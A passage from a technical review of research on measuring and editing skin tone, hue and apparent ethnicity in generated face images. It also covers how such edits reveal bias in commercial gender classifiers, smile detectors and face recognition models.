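is 0° for pure red and 90° for pure yellow. Thong and colleagues use L* as the measure of skin tone and h* as the measure of skin hue. Earlier fairness tests often used the individual typology angle, which cosmetics researchers developed to describe how Caucasian skin tans:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50)/b*) × 180°/π.

The last factor converts radians to degrees, and a higher angle means lighter skin.

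The 40 western European faces in *Skin coloration is a culturally-specific cue for attractiveness, healthiness, and youthfulness* had average values of L* = 59.0, a* = 8.3 and b* = 14.1. A face with these values has a hue angle of arctan(14.1/8.3) = 59.5° and an ITA of arctan((59.0 − 50)/14.1), about 33°, which is in the "intermediate" category in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*.

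If the skin turns redder, to a hue angle of 35°, while its lightness and colour strength stay the same, b* falls to 9.4 and ITA rises to about 44°. This puts the skin in the "light" category, although it is no lighter. Because ITA and h* both depend on b*, an edit to hue alone would seem to change tone as well. Thong and colleagues chose plain L* to avoid this. *TrustSkin* (2025), a study of recognising emotions in faces, replaces ITA with lightness and hue for a similar reason, and because ITA is sensitive to lighting.

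Lightness and hue do not fully specify a colour, which also has a strength, called chroma. Halving both a* and b* lowers the chroma and makes the skin greyer, but leaves L* and h* unchanged. *An investigation of the influence of skin colour on the perception of femininity and masculinity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which skin of lower chroma looked whiter to observers. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) uses chroma along with the hue angle to measure how much skin colour varies among generated people. An edit could leave Thong and colleagues' two measures unchanged and still change how white a face looks.

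### The skew of the training photographs

Thong and colleagues measure skin colour in a photograph without human raters. They isolate the skin pixels, sort them into five groups of similar colour, and discard the two darkest groups, which tend to be shadow or facial hair. They then average the typical L* and h* of the other three, weighted by size. A face counts as light if L* is above 60 and as yellow if h* is above 55°.

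The example face would therefore count as dark and yellow, although its ITA is above 28°, the threshold fairness studies commonly use for light skin. The comparison is a little unfair, because the published averages include the shadowed pixels that Thong and colleagues drop, but it shows how much classifying skin as light or dark depends on the chosen threshold.

They applied the measure to FFHQ and to the 30,000 photographs of CelebAMask-HQ (CelebA-HQ with the parts of each face outlined). They also applied it to 10,000 images from each of two generators trained on FFHQ, StyleGAN3 (the successor to StyleGAN2) and P2 (a diffusion model).

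| Share of faces | Light, red | Light, yellow | Dark, red | Dark, yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebAMask-HQ | 47.0% | 27.5% | 19.3% | 6.3% |
| FFHQ | 52.8% | 13.4% | 29.1% | 4.7% |
| StyleGAN3 | 53.1% | 13.5% | 28.7% | 4.8% |
| P2 | 53.3% | 12.0% | 30.1% | 4.6% |

StyleGAN3's shares are all within 0.4 percentage points of FFHQ's, and chance could produce differences that small in a sample of this size. P2 generated a slightly smaller share of yellow-hued faces than FFHQ contains.

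Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, give a reason to expect a larger distortion. They scored every FFHQ photograph with StyleGAN3's trained discriminator. Lighter, brighter and redder images got higher scores, and raters labelled none of the 100 highest-scoring faces as Black. Some of the highest-scoring colours were rare in the photographs, so the discriminator was not simply favouring common colours. Grissom and colleagues argue that a biased discriminator will make the generator biased too. The table shows no sign of this in StyleGAN3, although its four broad categories could hide shifts within them.

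The table also suggests that tone and hue might be easy to separate because they are barely correlated in FFHQ. If they were unrelated, 6.1% of faces would be both dark and yellow. The actual figure is 4.7%, which gives a correlation of only about −0.08 between the two labels. Träuble and colleagues showed that training pushes a generator to mix attributes that go together in the photographs. Lip size and skin colour are harder to separate.

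Hue also matters for ethnicity. In their paper's supplement, Thong and colleagues measured skin lightness and hue in the Chicago Face Database, a set of portraits taken under controlled conditions with self-reported ethnicity. Lightness alone separated the Black and White groups, but Asian faces were mostly on the yellow side, and Latino and White faces were about equally light but varied more in hue.

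This also makes it hard to learn about hue from unedited photographs. Thong and colleagues tested the algorithm that Twitter had used to crop pictures on 22,500 pairs of portraits from this database and its Indian extension. It favoured light skin over dark (a 61% preference) and red over yellow (58%). But the red and yellow groups also differ in ethnicity, so the algorithm may have responded to the eyes, the hair or some other feature instead of hue. An experiment that changes only hue would avoid this problem.

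### Finding and checking the two directions

Thong and colleagues used Shen and colleagues' boundary method. They trained a classifier on CelebAMask-HQ to distinguish light skin from dark and red skin from yellow, then used it to label 500,000 random StyleGAN3 faces. They fitted two linear boundaries, one for tone and one for hue, to the latent codes of the faces classified with the highest confidence. Because the labels came from measured colour, the directions are easier to interpret than ones fitted to race labels. They do not describe projecting either direction against the other or against any other attribute.

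Next they inverted all 30,000 photographs with a trained encoder and moved each latent code towards lighter, darker, redder and yellower skin, producing 120,000 edited faces. For comparison, they tried a direction for CelebA's "pale skin" label. The paper reports the lightness and hue of three example faces under every edit. The table gives the change in these values from each face's unedited reconstruction.

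| Edit | Change in L* (faces 1, 2, 3) | Change in h* (faces 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter | +9.8, +14.3, +5.3 | −1.0°, −1.4°, −0.1° |
| Darker | −13.7, −20.7, −9.8 | −0.1°, +3.5°, +0.9° |
| Redder | +2.2, +7.6, −0.8 | −10.0°, −12.9°, −13.8° |
| Yellower | −0.4, +2.3, +3.8 | +8.5°, +6.9°, +10.4° |
| More "pale" | +7.6, +16.1, +8.5 | +1.1°, +7.4°, +3.5° |
| Less "pale" | −7.0, −16.9, −10.8 | −3.2°, −8.6°, −4.3° |

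The tone direction changed lightness a great deal and hue very little. The hue direction separated the two nearly as well, except on the second face, the darkest of the three. Making that face redder also raised its lightness by 7.6 points, more than half the increase from the edit meant to lighten it. The "pale" direction changed both lightness and hue in all three faces, so an effect of that edit could be due to either.

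Thong and colleagues conclude that they can control lightness and hue independently. This fits the numbers for the tone direction, but only approximately for the hue direction. The numbers come from three faces, and the paper gives no averages for the full set.

The independence is also only between two colour measurements, L* and h*, which use only skin pixels. They would not show whether the tone direction thickened the lips, narrowed the nose or added eye make-up. Nobody rated the edited faces for hair length, age or make-up, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did with theirs. Two perfectly separate colour directions could still both change face shape in the same way.

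### What the edits did to commercial classifiers

Thong and colleagues ran the edited faces through three commercial products (Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Microsoft Azure and Clarifai) and a public model trained on FairFace. They used CelebA's labels for gender and smiling, which a professional company had supplied, as the correct answers.

They compared each edited face with its unedited reconstruction rather than the original photograph, because inversion had already changed the picture. In their example portraits, inversion altered the background or the direction of the gaze, and it also changed the skin. The first face lost 5.4 points of lightness and became 4° yellower before any edit, which is more than most of the unintended changes in the table. Had they used the originals, they would have attributed the effects of inversion to skin colour. Using reconstructions removes those effects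 but not any side effects of the edit itself.

| Gender accuracy (%) | Men: reconstructed | Men: lighter | Men: darker | Women: reconstructed | Women: lighter | Women: darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 94.82 | 90.66 | 97.73 | 99.67 | 99.84 | 98.84 |
| Azure | 95.80 | 92.59 | 97.72 | 99.78 | 99.91 | 99.11 |
| Clarifai | 85.94 | 80.14 | 92.20 | 95.31 | 96.04 | 93.04 |
| FairFace model | 92.91 | 87.56 | 96.57 | 99.49 | 99.77 | 98.21 |

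All four classifiers labelled more faces female when the skin was lighter and more faces male when it was darker. AWS accuracy on men fell from 94.82% to 90.66% when their skin was lighter. The overall accuracies imply that about 11,000 of the photographs show men, so the drop amounts to roughly 460 more mistakes.

Darkening the faces raised the AWS error rate on women from 0.33% to 1.16%, and Azure's from 0.22% to 0.89%, three to four times as many mistakes. These increases are in the direction one would expect from *Gender Shades*, but are far smaller than the gaps reported there. Combining the results for men and women hides the increases. AWS did better overall on the darkened faces (98.27%) than on the reconstructions (97.88%), because it gained more on men than it lost on women.

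Hue had little effect on gender classification, except that Clarifai's accuracy on men fell by 1.4 points with yellower skin. It had a large effect on smile detection. Redder skin lowered Azure's accuracy on non-smiling faces from 80.84% to 69.76% and AWS's from 93.66% to 86.38%. Yellower skin led to fewer predicted smiles, and AWS's accuracy on smiling faces fell from 92.80% to 87.97%. Lighter skin, like redder skin, led both products to predict more smiles.

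The classifiers may use redness as a cue. The redder direction may also have changed the mouth slightly, for example by reddening the lips or lifting their corners. Denton and colleagues' smile experiment has the same ambiguity. Thong and colleagues acknowledge that their editing method struggles with spurious correlations and that their results depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

### Why the transect study found almost no effect

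Balakrishnan and colleagues, in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, concluded that skin tone has a negligible effect on gender classification. Thong and colleagues borrowed the idea of transects from that paper but found an effect in every classifier they tested. The experiments differ in several ways, each of which could explain part of the disagreement.

The choice of classifier explains little. One of Balakrishnan and colleagues' two classifiers was trained on FairFace, as was the public model that Thong and colleagues tested, though the two networks are not identical. The public model's accuracy on men fell by more than five points with lighter skin.

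Statistical methods may explain more of the difference between the two studies' results. In Thong and colleagues' data, darkening skin lowers errors on men and raises them on women, and the single skin coefficient in Balakrishnan and colleagues' regression partly averages out these opposite effects. Balakrishnan and colleagues' separate comparisons for men and women avoid this but are less precise, because their 5,335 faces include only about 670 for each combination of gender, hair length and skin tone. At an error rate of 10%, the difference between two groups of that size is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, so the test could miss a one-point change and might miss a four-point change. Thong and colleagues compared the same 30,000 faces before and after each edit, which can detect much smaller changes.

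Balakrishnan and colleagues also removed faces whose gender raters found ambiguous, which made sense for their purpose because such faces have no clear correct answer. But a small effect of skin tone is most likely to change the label of a face near the border between male and female, so removing these faces would tend to hide it.

In the transects, the correct labels came from people who judged each face after the edit, whereas Thong and colleagues' test used the gender recorded for the original photograph. If lightening a man's skin makes him look more feminine to people as well as to the classifier, only Thong and colleagues' test counts the new label as an error. This is only a possibility, because they report no human ratings of their edited faces.

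Wang and colleagues took one photograph of a Chinese man and one of a Chinese woman, and recoloured only the skin, leaving the eyes, eyebrows and lips alone. They used whiteness levels from 50 to 80, where whiteness combines high lightness with low chroma, and hue angles from 30° to 70°. Forty young Chinese adults, half of them women, judged each version. The man looked significantly more feminine as his skin became whiter. The woman's femininity did not change significantly, and hue had no significant effect on either face. This resembles Thong and colleagues' results for gender, where lightness mattered and hue hardly did. However, the study used only two faces and participants from one country, and the researchers suggest that Chinese fashions in male beauty influenced the answers.

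*Effects of facial skin pigmentation on social judgments in a Mexican population* compares photographs of men from the Me'Phaa, an Indigenous people of Mexico, with photographs of European American men. Lightening the Me'Phaa faces lowered their average masculinity rating from 6.18 to 5.97. The unedited European American faces averaged 5.14, so skin colour accounted for about a fifth of the difference between the groups, and other features presumably accounted for most of the rest. Darkening the European American faces had no significant effect. Skin colour does seem to affect how people judge gender, but not always, and sometimes only a little.

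The edit may also have made the men more feminine in other ways. Women have lighter skin than men on average, according to *Sexual Dimorphism* (2024). If that holds among the generated faces, the light-skinned group contains more women than the dark-skinned group, and a boundary between the groups can capture some gender differences along with colour. Denton and colleagues balanced their groups for gender to prevent this, but Thong and colleagues describe no such step. If their boundary did capture gender differences, the classifiers may have responded to a softer jaw or make-up that the edit introduced along with the lighter skin.

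Muthukumar and colleagues' recolouring cannot reshape a face because it only changes the colour of pixels, but its effect was small. They preferred it to GANs partly because GANs are trained on biased collections of celebrity photographs. Applying both methods to the same photographs and asking people to rate the results would show how much of the change in Thong and colleagues' experiment came from colour alone.

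### Lighting and cameras

The lightness of skin in a picture also depends on how much light fell on it. Feng, Bolkart and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation*, explained why a close-up of a face cannot settle the matter. They wanted to build 3D avatars from photographs, which requires the albedo, meaning the colour of the skin itself apart from the light on it. For a matt surface, each pixel is a product:

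colour in the image = albedo × shading.

Dark skin in bright light and light skin in dim light can produce exactly the same picture. For example, an albedo of 0.2 under light of strength 3 gives a brightness of 0.6, and so does an albedo of 0.6 under light of strength 1. Estimating albedo from the face alone therefore requires a guess, and the methods of the time defaulted to light skin and dim light. Most of them relied on a statistical model of face colour built from 200 white people.

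To measure the error, Feng and colleagues rendered 3D scans of 206 heads in 50 lighting environments, which gave 2,163 pictures of faces with known skin colour. They scored each method by how many degrees its ITA was off:

| Average ITA error | Lightest skin type | Darkest skin type |
|---|---|---|
| DECA, an earlier method | 9° | 84° |
| Feng and colleagues' method, with the older face colour model | 12° | 46° |
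| Feng and colleagues' method, with a balanced face colour model | 12° | 18° |

Their method, TRUST, uses the whole scene as well as the face, since the surroundings show how bright the light was. It also assumes that all the faces in one picture are under the same light, so it attributes differences in colour between them to their skin. A version that used only the face and was trained on similar data had nearly the same average error, but its errors were about two and a half times as uneven across skin types.

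FFHQ portraits are cropped closely around the face and show little of the scene. Thong and colleagues' labels are based on L*, which is high for both pale skin and brightly lit skin, so their tone direction may mix skin tone with lighting.

Thong and colleagues tested the effect of lighting by using another network to relight portraits from different directions and at different strengths. L* changed by up to 6 points, more than the lightening edit changed it in the third example face. Hue stayed stable, so it looks like the more reliable measure.

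That stability holds only when the colour of the light doesn't change. *TrueSkin* (2025) describes a portrait of a woman under strong red light, which makes her skin pixels measure as far too red. Her skin is pale, but this is visible only in a small, dimmer area in the middle of her face. Thong and colleagues themselves list colour casts, make-up and flushing among the things that alter measured skin colour in CelebAMask-HQ. Make-up can also distort comparisons between men and women. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* suggests that blush and contouring darkened women's measured skin in AI-generated portraits, while flatter or cooler lighting lightened men's.

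Even careful photography does not remove the problem. *Attractive and healthy-looking male faces do not show higher immunoreactivity* measured the same men's skin in calibrated photographs and with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that measures reflected light directly. The correlation between the two lightness measurements was between 0.27 and 0.46, depending on the part of the face. This mismatch may matter less when comparing averages across many people. In *Facial attractiveness and preference of sexual dimorphism*, replacing instrument readings with lightness from photographs did not substantially change the results.

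Thong and colleagues accept measuring apparent colour because that is what a classifier receives. Their experiment can therefore show whether a product treats faces differently when their skin pixels are lighter. If the edits also changed the lighting, the results are weaker evidence of how the product treats people with lighter skin.

In *Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images*, Yang, Rezk and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes of colour in close-up photographs of skin. They argue that a single skin-tone rating describes the colour in a photograph poorly, because that colour also depends on blood flow, lighting and camera settings. One of their networks compresses the colour of an image into a code of 256 numbers, only a few of which turn out to matter. A second network redraws the image from this code and a colourless version of the picture. To change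 the colour, they replace the code with one from another photograph or adjust one number at a time.

Yang and colleagues then photographed skin while changing one thing at a time: the skin's temperature (to alter blood flow), the camera's white balance, or the colour of the lamps. Each series of photographs traced a path through the code, and they could imitate the same change in other images by moving them along a parallel path. The causes did not each correspond to a separate number in the code. They describe the individual numbers as only partly interpretable, and found weak correlations between them.

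An ordinary greyscale picture does not work well as the colourless version because it still shows how dark the skin is, so the second network can take darkness from the picture instead of the code. When Yang and colleagues used ordinary greyscale to transfer the colour of one photograph to another, the result stayed about as dark as the second photograph. They fixed this by converting each training image to grey with a different random formula every time, so that its brightness was no longer a reliable guide to skin colour. They also converted all images to one standard colour before training a classifier to recognise malignant lesions. The classifier was right 76.4% of the time with the random formula and 72.2% with ordinary greyscale.

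The edits also faded scars and ink marks, because the code describes the colour of the whole image. A further step restores the original colour wherever the networks could not reproduce the unedited picture accurately. A face editor would have to protect the lips, eyes and hair in a similar way. It would also have to preserve the shape of the face, which does not appear in close-ups of skin lesions.

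## Changing a face's apparent ethnicity

Thong and colleagues could define light skin by a number measured from the pixels, but apparent ethnicity can't be measured that way. To find a direction for it, a researcher first needs a person or a classifier to sort faces into categories, and the direction then picks up whatever differs between the groups. Someone changing a face's apparent ethnicity wants to change some of these features, such as eye shape, but not others, such as age or lighting.

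It is also unclear whether the edited face should still count as the same person. A face with darker skin can plausibly be the same man in different light, but if his nose, lips, eyes and hair have changed too, people may see a stranger, and a face recognition program may fail to match the edited face to the original.

### Six versions of one face

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) ran the most thorough experiment with race directions. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* tests programs that decide whether two pictures show the same person. A fair comparison between groups needs many people from each group, all photographed in the same range of poses, lighting and expressions, which the researchers consider practically impossible with real photographs. The study adapts the transect method from Perona and Balakrishnan's earlier work on testing gender classifiers.

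Liang and colleagues used EG3D, a GAN that models the head in three dimensions and can therefore turn it by an exact angle. They generated 100,000 random faces, labelled each face's race and gender with the FairFace classifier, and fitted four SVM boundaries to the latent codes. One boundary separates men from women, and the other three each separate one racial group (Black, East Asian or White) from the other two combined. The researchers moved faces along the resulting directions, but do not describe using projection to remove age, lighting or any other attribute from the race directions.

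From each of 1,000 random starting faces, they made six versions, a man and a woman of each race. A human annotator kept 300 starting faces whose six versions looked realistic and matched the intended race and gender. A program then chose 100 of these with different shapes. It began with one face and repeatedly added the face that was farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen, using 3D meshes fitted to the faces to measure distance. It measured the distance between two starting faces by their closest match in any of the six groups, so it tended not to choose both if their shapes were nearly the same in even one group, for example as Black men.

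The results therefore come from race edits to the one in ten starting faces that passed both rounds, and edits to a random face would probably work less well.

Each of the 600 versions then received 16 variations: four other head angles up to 30 degrees to either side, four directions of light, four other ages and four other expressions. With the original, that makes 17 images per version and 10,200 in all. Liang and colleagues whited out everything except the head and arranged the images in pairs:

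- 12,000 pairs were meant to show the same person. Each combined one of the 600 versions with its own variations.
- 36,000 pairs were meant to show different people. Each combined a version with images made from another starting face, always of the same race and gender.

Because synthetic faces aren't of real people, there is no record of whether two pictures show the same person. Liang and colleagues therefore asked nine people to judge each pair on a scale from "likely same" to "likely different". They collected 555,000 ratings in total, 432,000 of pairs and 123,000 of single images.

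To turn the ratings into labels, they scored "likely same" as 0 and "likely different" as 1, dropped the two highest and two lowest of the nine ratings, and averaged the other five. A pair counted as the same person if the average was at most 0.3. If the five answer options are equally spaced, "possibly same" is 0.25, so the raters had to lean fairly clearly towards a match. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 gave much the same pattern of results.

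### Which groups the recognition models served worst

A face recognition model declares a match if the distance between the lists of numbers that it computes for two pictures is below a threshold. It can make two kinds of error:

false match rate = different-person pairs that it accepts ÷ all different-person pairs,

false non-match rate = same-person pairs that it rejects ÷ all same-person pairs.

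If a model accepts 3 of 300 pairs of photos of different people as matches, its false match rate is 1%. If it rejects 5 of 100 pairs of photos of the same person, its false non-match rate is 5%. Which error matters more depends on the use. A false match can lead police to the wrong person, and a false non-match can lock someone out of a phone.

Raising the distance threshold makes the model accept more pairs as matches, so false matches rise and false non-matches fall. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives a curve for each group, and a group with a lower curve is easier for the model whatever the threshold. In practice an operator sets a single threshold for everybody, which can put two groups at different points on their curves, so that one has more false matches and the other more false non-matches.

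Liang and colleagues tested three public research models. One used a method called SphereFace with a training set called VGGFace2. The other two used ArcFace, a popular method, with the training sets MS1MV3 and Glint360K. The researchers drew separate curves for pairs that differed in pose, lighting, expression and age:

| What differed within the pairs | Differences between groups |
|---|---|
| Pose | All three models were biased by race; ArcFace (Glint360K) did much worse on Black women |
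| Lighting | Fairly even, but ArcFace (MS1MV3) did clearly worse on Black and East Asian women |
| Expression | All three models did best on White men |
| Age | SphereFace did much better on White faces; all three models did worst on Black men |

Overall, the models made the fewest errors on White men and women, and more on Black and East Asian faces. Differences between men and women were less consistent. The group with the most errors depended on the model and on what else differed between the pictures, so an auditor who checked only one model, or only changes of pose, would have named the wrong group for some of the others.

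The transects had suggested that skin tone hardly affected two gender classifiers. The recognition result does not contradict this, because the race directions change skin colour, facial features and possibly hair together, and the experiment does not separate their effects. *GANDiff-FR* (Reaj, Fahad and colleagues, 2025) also found the highest accuracy on White faces, but its five groups each contain 200 different synthetic people, not matched versions of the same people.

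Some of the errors may also come from the generator rather than the recognition models. Different-person pairs always have the same race and gender, so the false match rate for Black men depends on how different the 100 Black men look from one another. If the "Black" direction made faces look more alike, the recognition models would confuse them more often, and the generator's fault would look like a fault in the models. The selection by face shape and the human ratings, which showed no statistical difference between groups, guard against this to some extent. But a five-point scale could miss a small loss of variety that would affect a recognition model's results.

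### One person or six

Liang and colleagues describe their images as showing 600 intended people, so the Black and White versions of one starting face count as two people. They started all six versions of each face from the same code to keep everything except race and gender roughly constant. The experiment only partly tests whether this worked, which is the main question for anyone who wants to change ethnicity alone.

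Their main figure on identity plots the distance that a recognition model assigns to pairs of faces. It has three panels:

- In the first panel, both pictures come from the same starting face and the same group. These pairs got the highest similarity.
- In the second, the starting faces differ but the group is the same. The similarity was lower.
- In the third, both the starting faces and the groups differ, and the similarity was lowest.

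Comparing the last two panels, Liang and colleagues conclude that the model relies heavily on demographic group when it judges identity. The figure has no panel comparing two versions of the same starting face in different groups. *Supplementary Materials* (2023), which accompanies the study, extends the figure to the other models and to lighting, age and expression, but none of its captions mentions that comparison either. The human ratings don't include it because both faces in every rated pair had the same race and gender, so raters were never asked whether the Black and White versions of a face looked like the same person.

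The missing comparison would show how much of a face the race edit keeps. If a recognition model placed the two versions almost as close together as two pictures of one person, the edit would have kept most of the face. A distance as large as that between two strangers of different races would mean the edit had replaced nearly everything the model uses to tell people apart. That would be no problem for Liang and colleagues, who need only balanced groups of distinct people, but it would be a serious problem for an experiment that presents the two versions as the same person with a different race.

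Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) provide some indirect evidence in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*. They reused these faces, which they named CausalFace, to study CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. They call the six versions of a starting face "six distinct synthetic people" but also assign all six to one "pseudo-identity", which illustrates how hard it is to decide whether a face still shows the same person after its apparent ethnicity changes.

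Hausladen and colleagues used CLIP to measure how much closer a face is to a phrase such as "a photo of a friendly person" than to "a photo of a person", across eight groups of traits including warmth and competence. They repeatedly drew pairs of pictures that differed in only one attribute and recorded how much the score changed. Swapping one starting face for another within the same group changed the scores more than changing the race or gender of a single starting face. By CLIP's measure, then, much of the starting face survives the edit. However, what survives may include the hairstyle, clothes and background as well as the face itself, and scores for traits like friendliness are a poor measure of whether the face still looks like the same person.

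They also compared the scores for "a photo of a person" between two versions of the same starting face. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.66 across pairs of groups, so one version's score predicts between 7% and 44% of the variation in the other's (the correlation squared). If the edit had shifted every score by the same amount, the correlation would have been 1. Either the edit affects some starting faces much more than others, or the score is sensitive to small differences in the pictures.

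### What else the race directions changed

Raters confirmed that the edits worked, but the survey question about race asked only for "skin color", on a scale from light to black (*Supplementary Materials*). The answers can show that the Black versions had darker skin than the others, but not that the East Asian versions looked East Asian. The evidence for that comes from the FairFace classifier that supplied the labels and the annotator who picked the 300 starting faces.

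Raters also judged how fake each image looked, and more than 70% of images in every group were rated "likely real" or "real for sure". Liang and colleagues dropped pairs with very fake-looking faces, which left 11,682 same-person pairs and 35,406 different-person pairs. They list four reasons why a face looked fake:

- Some men had hairstyles that are typical of women.
- Some images had ring-shaped artefacts.
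- In others, the generator had separated the head poorly from the background, which made the hair look unreal.
- The rest looked wrong to raters for less definable reasons.

The male hairstyles look like a failed gender edit that turned a female face male but kept its hair. Removing these images makes the test cleaner but also removes some long-haired men, and the transect study called for more such faces in training data.

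Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a direction can change attributes other than the intended one, and that the problem gets worse when an edit changes several attributes at once. The six versions of a face are therefore likely to differ in how many unintended changes they have. Turning a White man into a Black woman requires moving along both a race and a gender direction, whereas the White male version of the same face needs little change. Each group therefore mixes heavily and lightly edited faces in different proportions. If most starting faces looked White, as is common for generators trained on FFHQ, the Black and East Asian versions would have more unintended changes.

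The identity ratings have weaknesses too. Raters did not see the same person in a "significant number" of the pairs meant to show one, which could be due to the generator or to ordinary human disagreement. The typical spread among the nine raters was about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is more than one step of the five-point rating scale, although Liang and colleagues regard it as good consistency. Liang and colleagues suspected that raters might match faces by their near-identical hairstyles, so they repeated the analysis with the hair removed and found similar trends. They also could not ensure that the raters came from different parts of the world. People recognise faces of their own group better, so a one-sided pool of raters could make the labels for other groups less reliable.

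Hausladen and colleagues compared the brightness of each pixel across versions of the same starting face and found a side effect that the raters had no chance to report. Skin and hair differed as expected, but so did the background, which was lightest in the Asian versions and darkest in the White ones. Background brightness has nothing to do with race, so the race directions had evidently also captured differences in how people were photographed in the training images. Background differences could not affect the recognition test, because Liang and colleagues had whited out the backgrounds. But a direction that changes the light behind a head may also change the light on the face, which can't be whited out, and a rater would record that as a change in skin colour.

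The same worry applies to the most striking finding about CLIP. Black women's faces got extreme scores on many traits. Their competence scores, for example, were high for young faces and fell steeply with age. Hausladen and colleagues did not find these age trends in two collections of real photographs, where the six groups overlapped much more. They think that uncontrolled differences in pose, lighting and expression hide the pattern there. The pattern may also come partly from the edit, since any side effect of the "Black" and "female" directions would appear in all 100 edited faces of Black women but in few real ones.

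### Why one direction may not be enough

All the differences between the six versions lie along four fixed directions, so the Black faces in the benchmark are roughly the White faces shifted by the same amount in the same direction. Real groups also differ in how much their members vary, and in what ways. For example, Hausladen and colleagues note that a single "White" category merges Mediterranean and Scandinavian faces.

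A newer generator does not by itself restore this variety. *SynthFaces* (2026) used two recent generators, Arc2Face and Flux, to build a set of faces with balanced labels for age, race and gender. According to the paper, what those generators can produce still limits the variety within each group.

Naveh and Hel-Or, whose editor gives race several directions, argue that a single direction is an oversimplification even for gender. One person may think that hairstyle is the main difference between men and women, and another may point to face structure or a beard. Their method writes a code as a sum,

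w = P₀a₀ + P₁a₁ + … + P_N a_N,

where each block of directions P belongs to one attribute, the numbers a give the position of this face within the block, and P₀ covers everything without a label, such as clothes and background. The new race numbers come from another face, so two edits towards the same category can look different. In Liang and colleagues' method they would apply the same features to everyone.

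Identity is a harder case because it can't be placed on a scale from low to high, as Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)*. A recognition model describes identity with 512 numbers, so a single global direction is not suitable. Faces that look like the same person also tend to cluster tightly in latent space, so the directions that preserve identity differ from one face to the next. The researchers therefore compute new directions for every starting face.

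They divide the features of a face into those to hold fixed, y, and those to change, x. For a face with code z, they estimate how fast each feature responds to each number in the code. These rates form two tables, J_f for the fixed features and J_c for the changing ones. A small step δ then changes the fixed features by about J_f δ and the changing features by about J_c δ. The best step of a given length makes

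|J_c δ|² as large as possible while |J_f δ|² stays close to 0.

This is closely related to maximising the ratio of the two quantities, called a Rayleigh quotient, which gives the method its name. The researchers first set aside the directions that account for nearly all of the effect on the fixed features (95% or 99%, depending on a setting). Among the remaining directions, they find the ones that change x the most.

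An example with three numbers shows how a weaker edit can better preserve identity. Suppose that, near one face, a unit step in the first, second or third number changes hairstyle by 3, 2 and 1 respectively, and identity by 5, 0.1 and 0.1. The step that changes hairstyle fastest is proportional to (3, 2, 1). At length 1, it changes hairstyle by 3.7 and identity by 4.1. If we leave the first number unchanged, the step that changes hairstyle fastest is proportional to (0, 2, 1). At the same length, it changes hairstyle by 2.2 and identity by 0.1.

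These rates hold only near the starting face. The codes that share one identity form a curved surface, and a straight line that starts along the surface leaves it. If the surface were a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.1 along the tangent would end 0.005 outside it, but a step of 1 would end 0.41 outside. The researchers therefore recompute the directions after each short step so that the path follows the surface.

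Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this with StyleGAN2 on 50 random faces. They measured identity with ArcFace, hairstyle with the pixels of the hair, and face shape with 468 points on the face. Their directions gave a better balance between changing hair or face shape and preserving identity than random directions, directions chosen only to change the face, or directions chosen only to preserve identity. Curved paths changed hair and face shape as much as straight ones and preserved identity better. Each step is slow because the generator must draw 513 images, which takes 15 to 50 seconds on a powerful graphics chip.

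The researchers did not try to change race or ethnicity, and two of their results suggest that doing so would be difficult. When they edited gender, their method failed more often than an ordinary global direction. For most faces, a small change in the code hardly affects apparent gender, so the local rates are close to zero and noise overwhelms them. Apparent ethnicity probably behaves similarly, since a classifier or a viewer assigns most faces firmly to one category. The researchers suggest combining global and local directions, which for ethnicity might mean using a global direction to change the category and local ones to preserve the rest of the face.

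They also found that light-skinned starting faces led to more varied paths than dark-skinned ones, in a generator that mostly produces Caucasian faces. The same method may therefore not work equally well for making a Black face look White and for making a White face look Black.

Preserving identity also conflicts with changing ethnicity. Liang and colleagues found that recognition models, including ArcFace, place faces from different groups farther apart than faces from the same group. Holding the ArcFace numbers fixed would therefore preserve some of the information that distinguishes the groups and resist the intended change in ethnicity. Letting the numbers change removes that resistance, but also the guarantee that the person stays the same. Naveh and Hel-Or took the second approach when they left race out of their identity test.

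### Separate controls for skin, hair, eyes, nose and mouth

Another approach is to control visible features separately instead of using a single control for ethnicity. Yucer, Atapour Abarghouei and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Racial Phenotypes*, built a generator with separate inputs for five features that people associate with race: skin colour, hair colour, and the shapes of the eyes, nose and mouth. They consider racial categories ill-defined and want tests of face analysis programs to use features that can be measured in a picture instead.

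Their network has a code of 512 numbers, divided into blocks:

| Feature | What the researchers measure | Numbers in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Skin colour | Average brightness, saturation and redness of the skin pixels | 3 |
| Hair colour | The same three averages for the hair pixels | 3 |
| Left eye and right eye | Output of networks trained on the label "narrow eyes" | 125 each |
| Nose | Output of a network trained on the label "big nose" | 125 |
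| Mouth | Output of a network trained on the label "big lips" | 125 |

For the colours, the researchers use hand-drawn outlines of the skin and hair in CelebA-HQ, limiting the skin region to avoid beards and glasses. They use brightness as a proxy for melanin, treating brighter pixels as having less of it. Like Thong and colleagues' lightness measure, brightness also depends on the lighting, so they tried to reduce this effect by discarding photographs with prominent shading.

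To measure shapes, they cut out a small square around each feature, trained a network to predict the matching CelebA label, and kept the numbers from the network's last layer. Only the colour measures avoid subjective annotation, although they present both kinds of measure as a way to avoid it. The shape measures come from networks trained on people's opinions about, for example, whether a nose is big.

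Either of two encoders can produce the code. The first uses a separate small network for each feature to convert that feature's measurements, taken from a CelebA-HQ photograph, into its block of the code. The second estimates all the blocks at once from a whole photograph, without measurements. Another network is trained to identify which encoder produced a code, and the encoders are trained to make their codes indistinguishable to it, so that a block should mean the same thing whichever encoder filled it. The code then passes through a StyleGAN2 mapping network and generator.

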